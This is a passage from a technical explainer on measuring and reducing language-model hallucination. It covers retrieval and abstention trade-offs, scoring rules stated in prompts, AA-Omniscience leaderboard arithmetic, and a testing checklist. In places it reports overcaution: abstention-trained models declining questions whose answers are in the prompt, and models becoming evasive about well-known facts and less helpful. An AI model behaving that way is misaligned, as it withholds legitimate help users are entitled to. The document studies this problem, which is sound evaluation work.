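| Both | 795 | 735 | 615 | 29% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose retrieval without abstention, which makes three times as many errors as the combined system. The combined system scores higher when L is above about 0.21. Its gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains because retrieval and abstention remove some of the same errors. At L = 1, retrieval alone adds 340 points and abstention alone adds 200, but together they add 435.

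Of the 60 remaining errors, 35 are on questions that can't be answered as asked. Better retrieval can't remove these errors, so the developer should next train the model to spot false premises and missing details.

Searching only when the model is unsure would save 700 searches. Suppose the 700 answers from the abstention-only system are kept, and searching on the other 300 questions gives 180 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 105 abstentions. The totals are 780 right and 115 wrong, for a score of 665 at L = 1 and 435 at L = 3. Searching on every question is therefore worth up to 0.10 points per extra search at L = 1 and 0.26 at L = 3.

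### Where the measures interfere

The example assumes that a model trained to abstain still uses good evidence when the prompt contains it. A model trained without retrieved text may have learned to decline whole types of question, and it may keep declining them even when the answer is in the prompt. The combined system correctly answers 220 questions in the phrasing-dependent and findable groups, where the model often depends on the retrieved text. If it declined more than 95 of these questions, its score at L = 1 would fall below that of retrieval alone. At L = 3, it would still score higher than retrieval alone even if it declined all 220.

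It is unclear how often this happens in practice. With retrieval, Wei and colleagues' TruthRL model scored about eight points lower on accuracy than the same model trained for accuracy alone. Some of the accuracy-trained model's extra right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the comparison doesn't show how many had support in the retrieved text. A developer can test for the problem directly by taking questions that the model can't answer from memory, adding a passage that contains the answer, and counting the abstentions. If there are many, the developer can add such questions to the training data both with and without the passage. The target is the answer when the passage is present and "I don't know" when it is absent.

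Search can also interfere with the other two measures. As Xie and colleagues found, search makes models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions, which is why the combined system gets 35 of these wrong, compared with 30 for abstention alone. Search can weaken a confidence signal too. If ten sampled answers all draw on the same passage, they will tend to agree even when the passage is wrong, so their agreement is better evidence that the passage is clear than that it is true. Developers who set a confidence threshold using answers from memory need to set it again for answers with retrieval.

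### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They chose a simple method in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

They ran four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in February 2026, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. In one condition, the question appeared on its own. In the others, it came with a scoring rule that offered partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to L = 0, 1, 3 or 9. At L = 0 there is no point in abstaining, so the model's second step was to pick the better of its two answers. The table gives average scores per question, without and with the second step.

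| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

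The consistency check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 points of accuracy, but its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, so the check is worthwhile if L is above roughly 0.5. Once the question states the rule, the second step raises every model's score at every penalty, so a developer can adopt it without accepting a lower headline figure.

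Stating the rule also helped without the second step. At L = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. At L = 0, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, because the model had been abstaining on questions it could sometimes guess correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate than o4-mini on the plain questions because it was more cautious.

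At L = 3 and L = 9, the consistency check again raised every model's score. Without it, all four scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Rescoring the answers to the plain questions at L = 3 gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. Gemini 3 Pro scores about −0.13 without the check and +0.34 with it, while GPT-5 scores about −0.83 without it and 0 with it.

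The gains at L = 0 are only 0.01 to 0.02 and come from choosing between answers rather than abstaining. Both procedures take three model calls instead of one. The check can't catch an error that a model makes both times. One row is slightly uncertain because the notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper names GPT-5.

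Kalai and colleagues note that they used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so their figures don't support a comparison between the models. They also note that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes plain questions more realistic, and that a test without a stated rule could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how harmful an error would be. They add that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess". The experiment shows that open rubrics remove a reason to reject the method, but it doesn't show that developers would then adopt it.

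### Reading a leaderboard

AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test of specialist knowledge, reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score separately. Models answer without search. The original instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or gave partly right answers on another 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. This is much higher than 12% because the rate covers only the questions Fable didn't answer correctly, and Fable often answered those wrongly instead of abstaining.

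The same arithmetic works for three models that Artificial Analysis (2026) compared when Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon. The scores at L = 3 and L = 9 come from rounded figures, so the last column could be off by up to about ten points.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | +67 | +43 | −29 |
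| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | +48 | +13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | +54 | +44 | +17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | +46 | +42 | +29 |

Fable is clearly best at L = 1. At L = 3 it is level with both Gemini models, and at L = 9 Argon is best, although it answers only half the questions. These rankings assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. An open rubric would show whether Fable can become more cautious when a question requires it.

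Journalists have mistaken the hallucination rate for a share of all answers, which makes models look less reliable than they are. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions. That figure is a share of only the responses that weren't correct, measured at Carbon's medium reasoning setting. Voss also gives the model's accuracy as at least 45%, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, an article from deeplearning.ai, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, then reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%.

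Very small models can do well on this measure because it doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B came first on an earlier one from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model that gets 3 of 100 questions right and 1 wrong, and abstains on the other 96, has a hallucination rate of about 1%. It is almost useless without a search tool but could be quite useful with one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy but low hallucination rates may be well suited to working with tools, since they can pass the questions they can't answer to a tool.

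Including the hallucination rate in a larger score can also lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in version 5 of its Intelligence Index and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. A general index that penalizes errors is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. But suppose the non-hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong. It scores 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it then answers ten more questions correctly instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% and its score falls to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00. The net score doesn't fall when correct answers replace abstentions.

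Scores from the first version of the test aren't comparable with those from v1.1. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result. Gemini 3 Pro led the first version with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark, but hallucination rates remain high*. Carbon's 54 points on the revised test are clearly an improvement, but the 41-point difference isn't a valid measure of its size. Memorised questions seem to be a minor problem, because the average difference between 86 models' scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points.

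Hedged answers do poorly on AA-Omniscience. One of the original grading examples is a question about who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The response is an admission of not knowing, followed by Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is correct, but the grader has to count the response as not attempted. A model trained to offer doubtful answers as guesses, as Yona and colleagues recommend, would get no credit for them.

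### Whether Gemini 4 closes the discrimination gap

Gemini 4 Carbon's results bear on the conjecture by Yona and colleagues that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to avoid large losses. At the high setting, Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it answered, but it left 37% of all questions unanswered or only partly answered. The loss depends on how many of those it would have got right, and the leaderboard doesn't give that number.

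We can work out the possibilities by treating the decision to answer as a confidence score with two values. Its AUROC is then (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of its right answers that the model gives rather than withholds, and b is the same share for its wrong answers. In the table, we assume that Carbon would not change the answers it already gives.

| Accuracy if Carbon had to answer everything | Right answers it now withholds | AUROC of its decision to answer |
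|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.93 |
| 65% | 11% | 0.88 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.84 |
| 75% | 23% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 28% | 0.75 |

In a simulation by Yona and colleagues that starts from 75% accuracy, a system with an AUROC of 0.85 has to withhold about 28% of its right answers to reduce errors to 5% of all questions. Carbon already has that error rate and would withhold 23% in the comparable row. Its discrimination is therefore probably near the top of the 0.70–0.85 range they collected, or above it. A two-valued score also tends to understate the discrimination that a finer confidence score would show.

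That would weaken the conjecture without refuting it. Yona and colleagues call the loss negligible when it is below 5%. To meet that threshold, Carbon could be no more than 61% accurate when it has to answer, which means it could get only about 8% of the withheld questions right. Artificial Analysis or Google could settle this by running the same questions with an instruction to always give a best guess.

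Developers' reports differ in what they measure. Kalai and colleagues trace the name "net score" to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. They also note that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported accuracy tests such as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published similar results. Google DeepMind (2025) scores recall, search and faithfulness to a supplied document separately in its FACTS benchmarks. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell 55% on search but only 35% on recall. A single combined figure would not have shown that much of the improvement came with a search tool.

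### A test checklist

Yona and colleagues warn that many claims to have reduced hallucination come from moving along an existing trade-off, for example by making a model abstain more often. A better method gives more right answers at the same error rate. They also warn that training a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts and less helpful with reasoning, code and creative work. A developer can check for both problems, and for the others above, as follows:

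- **Questions.** Include all four knowledge types, in roughly the proportions that users ask them. With 1,000 questions, a measured error share of 6% is accurate to about 1.5 percentage points either way. With 100 questions, the margin is nearly 5 points.
- **Grading.** Grade a sample by hand to find out how often the automatic grader is wrong. Decide beforehand how to count hedged and partly right answers.
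- **Counts.** Publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each knowledge type and subject. Readers can then calculate any measure they prefer.
- **Trade-off curve.** Vary the threshold and plot right answers against wrong ones. Compare methods at the same error rate, and reuse the same sampled answers for both where possible, as Kalai and colleagues did to reduce noise.
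- **Penalties.** Score the system at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9, once with plain questions and once with the rule stated. A system that answers the same questions at every stated penalty isn't adjusting to the stakes.
- **Forced answers.** Run the test once with abstention forbidden, to count the right answers that the system normally withholds.
- **Search.** Test with search on, with search off, and with results that are irrelevant or false. Count needless searches, and abstentions when the retrieved text contains the answer.
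- **Unrelated tasks.** Before and after any training, test mathematics, code, creative writing and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Report lost performance there alongside the reduction in errors.
- **Repeat runs.** Test again after a change to the model, the search index or the prompt, because each can shift the confidence scores that the threshold depends on.
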